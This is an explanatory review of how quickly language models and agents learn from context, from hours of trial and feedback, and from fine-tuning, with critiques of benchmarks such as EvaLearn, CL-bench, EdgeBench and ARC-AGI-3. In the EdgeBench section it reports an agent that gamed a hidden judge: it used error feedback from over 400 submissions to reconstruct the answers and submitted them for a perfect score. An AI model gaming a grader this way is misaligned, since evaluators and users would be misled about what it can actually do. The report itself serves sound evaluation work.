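| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8% | 25.5% | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 32.7% | +0.1 |
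| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 31.3% | 31.2% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5% | 41.5% | −2.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 57.1% | 51.6% | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | 46.4% | −9.3 |

Of the three models that did best on separate problems, one gained the most and the other two lost the most. Changes of a point or two could easily be due to chance, but those at the top and bottom of the table are too large to be.

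An overall score can also hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. GPT-4o improved from 43.3% to 61.3% in mathematics but got slightly worse at logic, which makes up more than half of the problems. Seven of the nine models got worse at summarising. The researchers suggest that summarising relies on abilities learned in training, and that the extra material interferes.

DeepSeek-R1 may have learned something from the feedback even though its performance fell. The comparison measures only the net effect, and the long, cluttered input may have hurt R1 more than the feedback helped. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that R1's developers found it performs worse when the prompt includes worked examples.

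The kind of feedback matters too. In another version of the test, the models saw the correct answers to earlier problems instead of comments on their own answers. Most models did better with the comments, and seven of the nine reached their first right answer sooner.

### What a slope over seven problems can show

If a₁ to a₇ are the average accuracies at the seven positions, the slope of the fitted line is:

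slope = [3(a₇ − a₁) + 2(a₆ − a₂) + (a₅ − a₃)] / 28

This formula can favour the slower learner. Here are two invented models that both go from 30% to 50%:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns after one problem | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.1 |
| Learns after three problems | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 4.3 |

The model that needed three times as many problems has twice the slope, because a straight line fits a jump in the middle better than a jump at the start. A slope of 2.1 could also come from a model that improves steadily and gains only 13 points by the end. The accuracy at each position would distinguish these cases.

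Some slopes could also be due to chance. With 182 sequences and an accuracy of about 35%, the slope has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points per problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall slope of 2.08, the highest of any model, is about three times that, so it probably reflects a real improvement. But only 17 sequences test sequential reasoning, which raises the standard error to about 2.3. *EvaLearn* describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking's slope of 1.89 on these sequences as meaningful learning, although a model that learned nothing could easily have got the same slope by chance.

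The order of the problems can also affect the slope. Each problem appears in only about two sequences, so it can't appear equally often in all seven positions. If easier problems come later, accuracy will rise without any learning. Researchers could check for this by plotting accuracy in the same order when the problems are given separately. This check matters because a model can have a steep slope without benefiting from feedback overall, as with DeepSeek-V3, which had one of the steeper slopes but did slightly worse with feedback than without.

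### Material that models have not seen

A model that solves more sliding puzzles after seeing a few may only be remembering how such puzzles work. A test can rule this out only if the context contains something the model could not have learned in training. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) has 500 such contexts and 1,899 tasks based on them. Some contexts are tens of thousands of tokens long. Experts spent an average of about 20 hours writing each context with its tasks and marking criteria.

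Three kinds of context keep models from relying on what they already know. Some are fictional, such as the legal system of an invented country or a programming language with its own syntax. Others are altered versions of real material, with changed historical events or scientific definitions. The rest are real but obscure or very recent, such as the manual for a new product.

Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks in *CL-bench*. Scores on the benchmark therefore come close to measuring what a model learned from the context, like scores in the children's crocodile game.

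The ten models in the original study, all from 2025, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%, partly because it more often broke constraints stated in the context. Giving GPT-5.1 more time to reason raised its score slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

The models did much better at applying rules than at working them out. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks that involved looking up and applying legal provisions. The ten models averaged only about 12% on tasks that required finding patterns in data or working within a simulated environment. All the models tested at different input lengths did worse as the inputs got longer.

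Prior knowledge can still raise a model's score when the material is invented. An invented legal system has courts and precedents, and an invented programming language may have loops and variables, so a model that knows real law or Python starts with an advantage. Children who had practised blending sounds at school had the same kind of advantage in the crocodile game. Testing the model without the contexts can't detect this, because knowing Python only helps once the model has read the rules of the new language.

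When material has been altered, a model that knows the real version has to ignore it, so the score partly measures how readily the model sets aside what it learned in training. Recent material is new only to models trained before it appeared. Dou and colleagues have also published their data, so later models may have trained on the tasks themselves. Testers should therefore repeat the check for every new model by running the tasks without their contexts.

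Researchers can test how well models learn from context without inventing new material by using an obscure human language. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether models could translate Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters they shared with a correct translation. The best models of the time scored 44.7 from Kalamang to English and 45.8 from English to Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The following year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as the person.

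Seth Aycock and colleagues found in 2024 that almost all of the improvement came from the grammar book's translated example sentences, and its grammatical explanations contributed very little. The book is also freely available online, so newer models may have been trained on it.

### Learning the content but missing the rules

*CL-bench* gives a model credit for a task only if it meets all of the task's yes-or-no criteria, which number about 17 on average. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would solve only 24% of tasks with 17 criteria.

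In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1, at a medium reasoning setting, met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. In 281 cases it missed just one criterion, and three-quarters of the missed criteria in those cases were about format, procedure or similar rules. For example, a context might explain how to find anomalies in a stream of events and also require a particular warning whenever an event number is missing. A model that finds the missing number but leaves out the warning fails the whole task.

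At least 55% of all the criteria test rules like this, and at least 23% test facts (the rest were hard to classify). Nearly all the rules can be found in the context, but most can't be guessed from the question. This may be why none of the twelve existing techniques the researchers tried, including several for finding relevant passages, raised GPT-5.1's score by more than a point. A search based on the question is likely to miss a formatting rule elsewhere in the document.

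The researchers then had GPT-5.1 list each task's requirements, draft an answer, check it against the list and correct any mistakes. GPT-5.1 solved 28.1% of the tasks this way, and Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 16.1% to 22.3%. GPT-5.1 did worse than usual with lists that did not match the task, so the extra steps alone do not explain the gain.

GPT-5.1's lists covered 94% of the rules that the markers were looking for, so it could usually find the rules when told to look for them, but it often failed to apply them without that instruction. To that extent, the new method elicited an ability that GPT-5.1 already had, and the original score understated what it could take from a context. Even with the lists, it failed more than 70% of the tasks.

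Whether strict marking is fair depends on what the score is for. An employer may have no use for a log that leaves out a compulsory warning. But in a measure of learning, it seems too harsh to give a model that missed one rule the same score as one that understood nothing. Marking each criterion individually would distinguish the two, but it would need its own test with the context removed, because a model might meet some criteria without reading it.

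*CL-bench* contexts are tidier than most of what people deal with at work. A companion test, *CL-bench Life*, has 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities, according to Epoch AI.

### Learning from their own games

Wang and colleagues tested how well models learn by trial and error, rather than by reading a manual. They used Twenty Questions, in which the model has to identify one of 157 words by asking yes-or-no questions, and scores higher the sooner it names the word. After five games, the model reviewed its results and wrote itself a short strategy, which it then used in new games.

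The researchers also had each model write a strategy from the rules alone, without having played. This control is important because writing any plan might help. They compared both with a strategy written by a person:

| Model | No strategy | From the rules alone | From the rules and five games | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.271 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.264 | 0.137 | 0.281 | 0.262 |
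| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.264 | 0.203 | 0.275 | 0.276 |

All three models improved with experience but got worse when they planned without it. The gains were small, though. Claude's was roughly equivalent to naming the word on the 11th question instead of the 13th. A player who halved the list with every question would need only seven or eight questions.

The results from the other game, Who is Undercover, are less convincing. Each player gets a secret word, and the players have to work out from one another's clues whose word is different. Wang and colleagues report that experience improved Claude's win rate by 25% and DeepSeek-V3's by 12.5%, but each improvement is one extra win in 32 test games. Claude won five games using a strategy based on experience and ten using a strategy based only on the rules. On competition mathematics, experience didn't help any of the three models. It also didn't help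 the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in Who is Undercover.

Eight students also played 20 games of Twenty Questions each, and all of them finished with a higher average score than Claude, the model that had made the best use of experience. The researchers conclude that people learn faster. The better evidence for this is that the students improved noticeably after a single game, while the models' progress was less steady. Claude's advantage from experience appeared mostly in the first five games and then shrank, and DeepSeek-V3 began to do worse after five. The students' higher averages are weaker evidence because they also depend on how well the students played at the start, and the students may simply have been better at the game.

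These models date from 2024, and newer ones seem to learn better from play. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play an obscure board game repeatedly and take notes. In July 2026, models scored no better after ten playthroughs than after two. By October, several leading models were completing two or three more of the game's 21 objectives with the extra practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more in one version of the test.

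### A few examples or many

Adding more examples to a language model's context can eventually make it less accurate. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave four small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, different numbers of solved mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, peaked and then fell. Two models designed for very long inputs, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, got sharply worse with more than 900 examples.

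A model did as well with three examples in its context as it did after fine-tuning on 5,000, but with fine-tuning, accuracy kept rising as more data was added. One explanation is that the three examples mainly showed the model what kind of answer to give. Hu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Min and colleagues, which found that the format of the examples matters more than whether their answers are correct. If so, the steep start of the curve comes largely from eliciting what the model already knew, and a model with a fast start may not be good at learning new material.

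The later decline does not always occur. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved considerably on many tasks when given hundreds or thousands of examples. The decline may occur because small models handle long inputs badly. If so, a small model's learning curve would reflect both its learning from the examples and its difficulty with long inputs.

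Model size also affected learning in Hu and colleagues' competitive games. Models of different sizes played against Qwen2.5-32B, with and without records of up to three earlier games. The records reduced the smallest model's win rate in the board game Stratego from 45% to 20%, but raised the largest model's from 60% to 80%. Each figure comes from only 20 matches, so individual results are unreliable, but the same pattern appeared across most of the games. Written advice about rules and strategy also made the smallest model worse and generally helped the larger ones. On logic puzzles and planning tasks, though, hints written by a larger model helped the smaller models most.

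Researchers can try to avoid long inputs by having the model summarise its experience. In Wang and colleagues' early trials, a strategy of about 250 tokens worked better than the full record of five games, which ran to between 5,000 and 12,000 tokens. On the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues set up for newer models, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained an average of 0.241 from experience when it worked directly from its context, but only 0.182 when it used a notepad. GPT-5.4's gain also fell with a notepad, from 0.189 to 0.156, but rose to 0.224 with a separate memory system called Mem0. Summaries lose detail, which may matter more for models that can make good use of long inputs.

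### Feedback, advice and hints

Hu and colleagues also studied learning from an instructor. A learner model received solutions to mathematics problems and, in one version, could ask one question about each. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on one set of problems rose by 25.7% with questions and 18.2% without. But the researchers fine-tuned the learner on the instructor's answers, so this result does not measure in-context learning.

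The *LearnArena* benchmark gives a model help in its context before each game, including a summary of the rules, up to three earlier games to review and suggestions from its opponent. GPT-4o had the highest average win rate of the ten models tested. But the benchmark reports only how often a model wins with this help, so a strong player that ignored the advice could score as well as a weak one that learned from it. Having the models play the same games without help would distinguish these two cases.

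None of these tests uses graduated prompts, the fixed series of hints that psychologists give to children. *EvaLearn* gives feedback after the model has answered, so the feedback can help only with the next problem. *LearnArena* gives suggestions before the game, whether or not the model needs them. Neither test measures how much help a model needs to solve a problem it has just got wrong.

Two of Zhong and colleagues' experiments used prompts similar to the vaguer hints in such a series. Asking GPT-5.1 to criticise its answer in general terms did not improve its score, but having it list the requirements in the context and check its answer against them did. If testers gave hints like these one at a time, and only after a wrong answer, they could count how many each model needed. *CL-bench* currently gives zero both to a model that left out a compulsory warning and to one that got the whole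 procedure wrong, though the first might need one vague hint and the second might need the solution.

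## How fast do AI agents improve through hours of trial and feedback?

The tests of in-context learning described so far mostly give a model a few problems or games to learn from. An agent working on a single job may get feedback hundreds of times and may still be improving its results after half a day. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* measured this improvement over about 38,000 hours of agents' work.

### Twelve hours with a hidden judge

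The benchmark has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimisation (searching for good solutions when there are too many to check), 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics, and 8 games. The researchers estimate that a task takes human experts 57 hours on average. They looked for tasks on which no current agent could reach the top score, so that there would be room to improve. They left out tasks that depend mainly on vision, since a low score could result from weak vision capabilities rather than slow learning.

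The agent works in one computing environment, and the judge program runs in another, which contains the hidden tests. When the agent submits its work, the harness copies it to the judge's environment, and the judge sends back a score, a list of passes and failures, or a diagnosis. At fixed intervals, the harness also takes a snapshot of the work and has the judge score it without telling the agent. These scores add points to the learning curve between submissions.

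Hiding the tests matters because an agent may learn to raise its score without doing the task. In an early version of one task, an agent had to predict how fluid flows behind a cylinder. It made more than 400 submissions, used the reported errors to work out the hidden answers, and submitted a table of them. The table got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best submission that used physics got 0.165. The researchers revised or dropped tasks with such loopholes but accept that some may remain.

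They gave five models three 12-hour runs at each task. These are the average scores out of 100, counting each agent's best result so far:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
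| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

### The log-sigmoid curve

The averages closely follow a curve that the researchers call a log-sigmoid, because it is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = Smax / [1 + (tmid / t)^β]

S(t) is the average score after t hours. Smax is the ceiling that the score approaches, tmid is the time when the score reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. When β is 1, the formula is the same as the one for the invented pupils Clara and Dan. With a β of 1, a ceiling of 54.8 and a midpoint of 49 minutes, the curve comes within a quarter of a point of every score for Opus 4.8 in the table.

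The researchers derive the curve from a simple model of work. A task consists of many small parts, each worth some points, and solving some parts helps the agent solve others. For example, an agent can find bugs once its program runs, and it can use a lemma it has proved in later proofs. Let x be the share of the attainable points that the agent has so far. Progress is slow when x is small, because the agent has few solved parts to build on, and slow again when x is near 1, because little is left to solve. In the simplest rule with this property, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x).

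The logarithm comes from an assumption about difficulty. If each step up in difficulty takes, say, twice as much searching as the one before, an agent that searches at a steady rate climbs one step every time its total working time doubles. Progress then depends on the logarithm of time:

dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

The solution is x / (1 − x) = (t / tmid)^β, which rearranges into the log-sigmoid. If β is 1, an agent that has half of the attainable points after one hour will have two-thirds after two hours and four-fifths after four.

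For this to work, any solved part has to be about as helpful as any other, and the tasks must have similar midpoints and speeds. The paper acknowledges that bottlenecks would break the pattern, as in a proof where everything depends on one difficult lemma. Single runs have long plateaus and sudden jumps rather than following the curve. In the gravitational-wave run, only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The smooth curve appears only in averages over many tasks, so it can't predict when an agent will solve a particular task. This limits its use for warning of a specific dangerous ability.

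### How much the fit proves

The curve fits the scores extremely closely, with an R² (the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for) of at least 0.997 for all five models over 12 hours. R² is at least 0.993 in longer tests, which lasted 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks.

The good fit is hardly evidence for the researchers' theory, because many curves with three adjustable numbers would fit well. An agent's best score so far can only rise, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. The log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.39 points, and the three other S-shaped curves the researchers tried had errors of about 0.40. Even a straight line on a logarithmic time scale had an error of only 0.72. The researchers say that they can't distinguish the S-curves with this data and that they prefer the log-sigmoid because of their theory.

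Predicting scores that the curve was not fitted to is a harder test. The researchers used only the first 6.5 hours to forecast the rest of each model's 12-hour curve, with a typical error of less than one point. But the averages rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have been fairly close. An accurate forecast based on only the first hour would be more useful and more convincing.

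The curve also starts from zero, because an agent that has submitted nothing has no points. Anything the model already knew therefore looks like very fast early learning. In the gravitational-wave run, the first valid submission earned nearly two-thirds of the final score. An early midpoint may mean the model learns quickly, or that it knew a lot to begin with.

### Learning or more tries?

An agent's best score can also rise through luck. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 65% of agents will succeed at least once in ten attempts without learning anything. One of the rival curves describes the simplest version of this process and fits almost as well as the log-sigmoid, so the shape of the curve can't show whether the agents were learning.

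The researchers tested this on 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 either worked on each task continuously for 12 hours, or made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and kept the best result. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. The extra 6.9 points can't come from having more tries, since the total time was the same.

This is the best evidence in the paper that agents build on their experience, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from what they learned. A restart discards the agent's unfinished work as well as everything it has found out. After ten hours of writing a compiler, an agent has most of the code, even if it has learned nothing that would help it write another. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a new agent the old code without the notes and feedback.

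In a related experiment in the paper, GPT-5.5 scored 42.6 on 14 tasks in one continuing session and 43.4 when the harness started a fresh session at least every two hours, leaving the files and notes in place. So clearing the context did no harm on average, and the files and notes contained whatever GPT-5.5 needed. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the half-finished work from that of the notes.

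Context length can affect scores. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. In the main comparison, Opus mostly ran with the longer context, while the other models whose settings the paper gives had 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Opus's final lead over GPT-5.5 was only 2.9 points, so the longer context may explain why it finished first. The GPT models also ran in OpenAI's harness, Codex, and the others in Anthropic's Claude Code, so each score reflects both the model and its harness.

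### Does learning speed double every three months?

The paper claims that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. To reduce the effect of prior knowledge, the researchers picked 18 tasks on which older and newer models had similar first scores, averaging about 7 out of 100. They defined learning speed as the average gain over two hours. They tested models released since September 2025 and fitted a trend to the two leading models at each date.

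The gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which is one doubling every 74 days. The fitted trend, with its three-month doubling time, would give only about a 5.4-fold rise over the same period. The difference shows how much the estimate depends on which models it includes.

The doubling time also depends heavily on the older models' small gains. For example, if GPT-5.5 gained 24 points, raising GPT-5-Codex's gain from 3 points to 4 would cut the ratio between them from eight to six and lengthen the doubling time from 74 days to 85. Any such trend must soon flatten on these tasks, even if the models keep improving. A model that starts at 7 points can't gain more than 93, so a gain of 24 could double only once more.

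Matching the first attempts was sensible, but it has a drawback that Bereiter would have recognised. On some of the chosen tasks, a newer model may have matched an older one only because its first attempt went badly. Its later scores would then tend to rise through regression to the mean, and the rise would count as learning. Models with equal first scores may also differ in what they already know. A model may know a good method but try it only after its first idea fails, in which case the feedback has prompted it to use something it already knew.

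A faster model may also fit more attempts into two hours. The researchers reply that newer models outside the GPT family did not submit more often, and that later models in general set a new best score with a larger share of their submissions. This only partly answers the objection, because a fast model can also run more of its own tests between submissions. Measuring the gain per token would help settle the question. The choice of unit can change the ranking, since GPT-5.4 had the highest share of useful submissions in the main comparison but finished 12 points behind Opus 4.8.

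Differences between harnesses are less of a worry here because the models at both ends of the eightfold rise ran in Codex. ByteDance sells AI models and has an interest in showing that they are improving fast, although none of the five in the main comparison is its own. It has released 51 of the tasks and its testing software, so others can check at least part of the work. Newer agents very probably gain more in two hours than those of late 2025. The exact doubling time is much less certain, and the paper doesn't show that the doubling will continue.

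### Counting actions and experiments

Measuring progress per action, instead of per hour, removes the advantage of working fast. *ARC-AGI-3* does this with its unfamiliar games. The score for each level is

level score = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

Here a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. A system that finishes a level with five times the baseline number of actions scores 4% on that level. To limit costs, the official test stops any system that takes more actions than that. The 1.15 caps the credit for beating the human baseline, so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for many bad levels.

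In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the next for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. The early levels are easy and mainly introduce the rules, while the later ones combine what the player has learned. The levels completed also limit the total score, so a system that finishes only three of the five can't score more than 40%.

Ten people try each game to set the baseline. For each level, the ARC Prize Foundation ranks those who finish by their number of actions and uses a count near the middle, such as the third of five. The baseline therefore represents a typical successful player. The Foundation keeps a game only if at least two of the ten people complete it.

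In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that finished only the first level of every game, but did so as efficiently as people, would have scored nearly 7%. GPT-5.5 did no better, with 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September. A system would get that score if it finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. It was on a lower reasoning setting for that run, so the higher score did not come from thinking harder. Its successor, GPT-6.2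 Astra, reached 100% with the same kind of harness in December, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Much of what looked like slow learning on the standard harness was therefore forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in July. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no hints about any game, and Astra's scores come from games that the public has not seen. By contrast, when researchers wrote a strategy for particular games into the harness for Opus 4.6, its score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0.0% on another.

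Those games are deliberately unlike the 25 public ones, so Astra can't have memorised them. Developers could still train a model on large numbers of similar invented games, which the Foundation regards as a form of overfitting. A model trained this way would need fewer actions in a new game, partly because it had already learned how such games tend to work. The scores show that current systems can work out these games as efficiently as people, but not how they gained that ability. A test also can't show which system learns fastest when several score 100%.

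*LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how models improve over a fixed number of experiments. Twelve models each get 30 tries at finding the best design in each of 55 scientific optimisation tasks, and see the result of each try before choosing the next. The main score is the area under the curve of the best result so far, so a model that finds a good design early scores higher than one that finds the same design on its last try. On 25 of the 55 tasks, the model with the best final result did not have the highest score.

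Zhang and colleagues compare each model with GP-UCB, a standard search algorithm that fits a statistical model to the results so far and next tries the design with the best combination of high predicted value and high uncertainty. It is a useful baseline because it has no scientific knowledge. A language model might beat it by learning more from each result or by making a better first guess, and either would raise the model's area under the curve. The researchers also test whether scientific context helps the models, which gives some indication of how much the models rely on prior knowledge.

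### Taking lessons to a new task

Agents in all these tests keep working on the same problem or game. In Asawa and colleagues' *Continual Learning Bench*, the agent instead moves on to a new item each time, and only what it has learned can carry over. The benchmark has 301 items in six areas: software engineering, signal processing, disease outbreak forecasting, database querying, strategic games and demand forecasting. The items share hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's habits.

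The benchmark compares results with and without earlier experience, which is a cleaner control than the restarts in *EdgeBench* because there is no half-finished work to carry over. Asawa and colleagues found that agents did gain from experience, but often read too much into the latest result or failed to apply what they had learned on one item to another. Dedicated memory systems did worse overall than keeping the experience in the context.

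The models also rank differently by gain per dollar. On Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a larger average gain than GPT-5.4, but it cost an average of $30.43, compared with $18.39 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 gained about 30% more per dollar.

How much an agent learns also depends on how much help it gets. *AhaBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated long collaborations, keeps the final test the same and varies what comes before it. In one part, a person teaches the agent a computation, which the agent must then apply to new inputs. The same model solved 94.0% of them after seeing an explanation and code, but only 6.0% after seeing just a question and its answer, when it had to work out the method itself.

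The board game in Epoch AI's EBR-bench requires agents to do both, and every game starts afresh. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) is the strongest evidence against the doubling claim. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored somewhat better than the leading models of a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher level. Epoch found no sign that the ability to learn during the test had improved. The comparison covers much the same period as the supposed eightfold rise.

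Besides the bad notes, the models did not learn to conserve cards. Players lose cards through "fatigue", and a day in the game ends when the cards run out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, with no improvement over 30 games. They also kept using similar decks instead of trying others. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, although a more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

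Both results may be right. In *EdgeBench*, a judge tells the agent what is wrong with its work, and the agent can fix that part and keep the rest. A board-game player has to work out why it lost, write down something useful, and play differently from the start. Models could get much better at the first kind of improvement without getting better at the second. The July result was also less certain because it came from only a few runs per model. An outside audit also found that the set-up for notes and memory probably held the models back.

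The extra objectives that Opus 5.5 completed show that more recent models do improve with practice. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra now scores above the median human on average and occasionally matches the best. Astra's first results depended on a single card that lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty. Epoch then banned the card, and its published score for Astra comes from a run without it.

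Epoch's scores show that the best models can now play as well as people after the same number of games, but they can't show which learned faster, because Epoch measured improvement differently for each. For models, it compares a run of ten games with a separate run of only two, in which the model has to do its best immediately. People can't be tested that way, so for the 13 who completed its study, Epoch compared their last two games with their first two. They knew that their first games would not count and may have tried less hard to win them, which would make their improvement look larger.

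## How fast do models learn when they are fine-tuned?

To draw a learning curve for fine-tuning, researchers train copies of the same model on different amounts of data and plot each copy's test score against the amount of data it was trained on.

### Drawing the curve

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) plots learning curves for 23 reasoning tasks, using 3, 5, 10, 30, 100 and, for most tasks, 150 examples per task. The test questions must be different from the training questions, since a model could raise its score on the training questions by memorising the answers.

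Training a single copy of a model and testing it along the way takes less compute than training a separate copy for each run length. But developers usually make the weight changes smaller towards the end of a run, which tends to improve the model, so a score taken halfway may be lower than the score from a complete run of half the length.

With only ten examples, the score depends heavily on which ten the researchers pick. They therefore repeat each run and average the results, using different random seeds that can change the choice and order of the examples. Many studies use three seeds, which gives only a rough idea of how much the scores vary.

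A poor choice of training settings can make a fast learner look slow. Suppose models A and B each train on the same 100 examples. At a low learning rate, A scores 42 and B scores 48. At a high learning rate, A scores 61 and B scores 52. Anyone who tried only the low rate would conclude that B learns faster. The best rate may also change with the number of examples, so researchers should tune it for each model at each number of examples. Any extra examples used for tuning should count towards the total, because a score "after 10 examples" is misleading if the tuning took another 200.

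### The shape of the curve

The simplest formula for a fine-tuning curve is a power law:

loss = C / D^β + E

The loss is the model's prediction error, D is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. C sets the height of the curve, and β sets its steepness. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the loss falls quickly at first and then levels off.

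This formula gives an infinite loss when there is no fine-tuning data, as if the model started out knowing nothing. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a corrected version, the rectified scaling law, with a term for what the model learned in pretraining (its main training, before any fine-tuning):

loss = B / (Dₗ + D^β) + E

Here Dₗ is the "pre-learned data size", and B does the same job as C. The table shows two invented models that differ only in Dₗ, with B at 20, β at 0.5 and E at 1:

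| Fine-tuning examples | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when Dₗ is 10 | 3.00 | 2.52 | 2.00 | 1.48 | 1.18 |
| Loss when Dₗ is 40 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.14 |

The first 100 examples lower the loss by 1.00 for one model and 0.10 for the other. The second model had less left to learn, so its smaller drop does not mean it learns more slowly.

Its curve also starts out nearly flat on a logarithmic axis. *LENSLLM* (2025) found a similar "pre-power" phase in real models, after which the loss follows a power law and is easier to predict. A forecast from only the first few points could therefore underestimate the improvement.

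The unit used to measure training data matters in fine-tuning too. A hundred examples of 1,000 tokens contain as many tokens as a thousand examples of 100, but *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that the number of examples and their length should be counted separately. Developers also often train on the same small set several times. According to *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), this makes fine-tuning behave differently from pretraining, and other researchers have modelled how each further pass adds less information. A learning curve should therefore be labelled to show whether its horizontal axis counts only distinct examples or includes repeats.

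Larger models usually learn faster when fine-tuned. In Hernandez and colleagues' formula for effective data transferred, larger models benefit more from their earlier training. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which used invented formal languages (sets of strings that follow strict rules), found no benefit from size once each model had reached its best performance. These results are compatible, because a small model may need more data to reach the same final score.

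The best evidence on how many exposures a model needs to learn an individual fact comes from pretraining. The curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their eight models implies that the fastest learner needs about 110 mentions of a fact for an even chance of recalling it, and the slowest about 840. The curve is only a rough guide, since it predicts 51–62% accuracy at 1,024 mentions, but the models scored 79–89% on facts with at least that many. Model size mattered most for rarer facts. The larger four models averaged 30% and the smaller four 27% on facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions, compared with 84% and 83% on more common facts. None of these models had more than 432 million parameters, so the pattern may not hold for today's much larger ones.

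A curve may also level off because the weights cannot store any more. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Developers often save money by training only a small set of added weights, which can store less than the whole model. *Bits That Count* reports that such limits predict when this cheaper method will do worse than training all the weights. The training method may therefore cause a plateau even when the model could learn more.

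### The same lesson by two routes

A fair comparison of fine-tuning and in-context learning uses the same model and the same material for both. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* points out that one earlier comparison used a larger model for fine-tuning than for in-context learning.

In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, fine-tuning often did better than in-context learning with as few as 10 to 100 examples. The best method was usually to combine the two by fine-tuning the model to answer questions with examples in its context. But Hu and colleagues had found that three examples in the context helped as much as 5,000 in fine-tuning. Which method is faster evidently depends on the model and the task.

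How fast a model appears to learn also depends on how closely the test resembles the training material. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models information they could not have known from pretraining, either by putting it in the context or by fine-tuning on it. With the same amount of material, models generally applied it more flexibly when it was in the context. For example, a model fine-tuned on "Ada taught Boris" may fail to say who Boris's teacher was, while a model with that sentence in its context can read the answer there. There were exceptions, and fine-tuning did better when the training data also included conclusions a model had drawn from the material in its context. A test that repeats the wording of the training material could therefore make fine-tuning look faster than a test that asks for inferences would.

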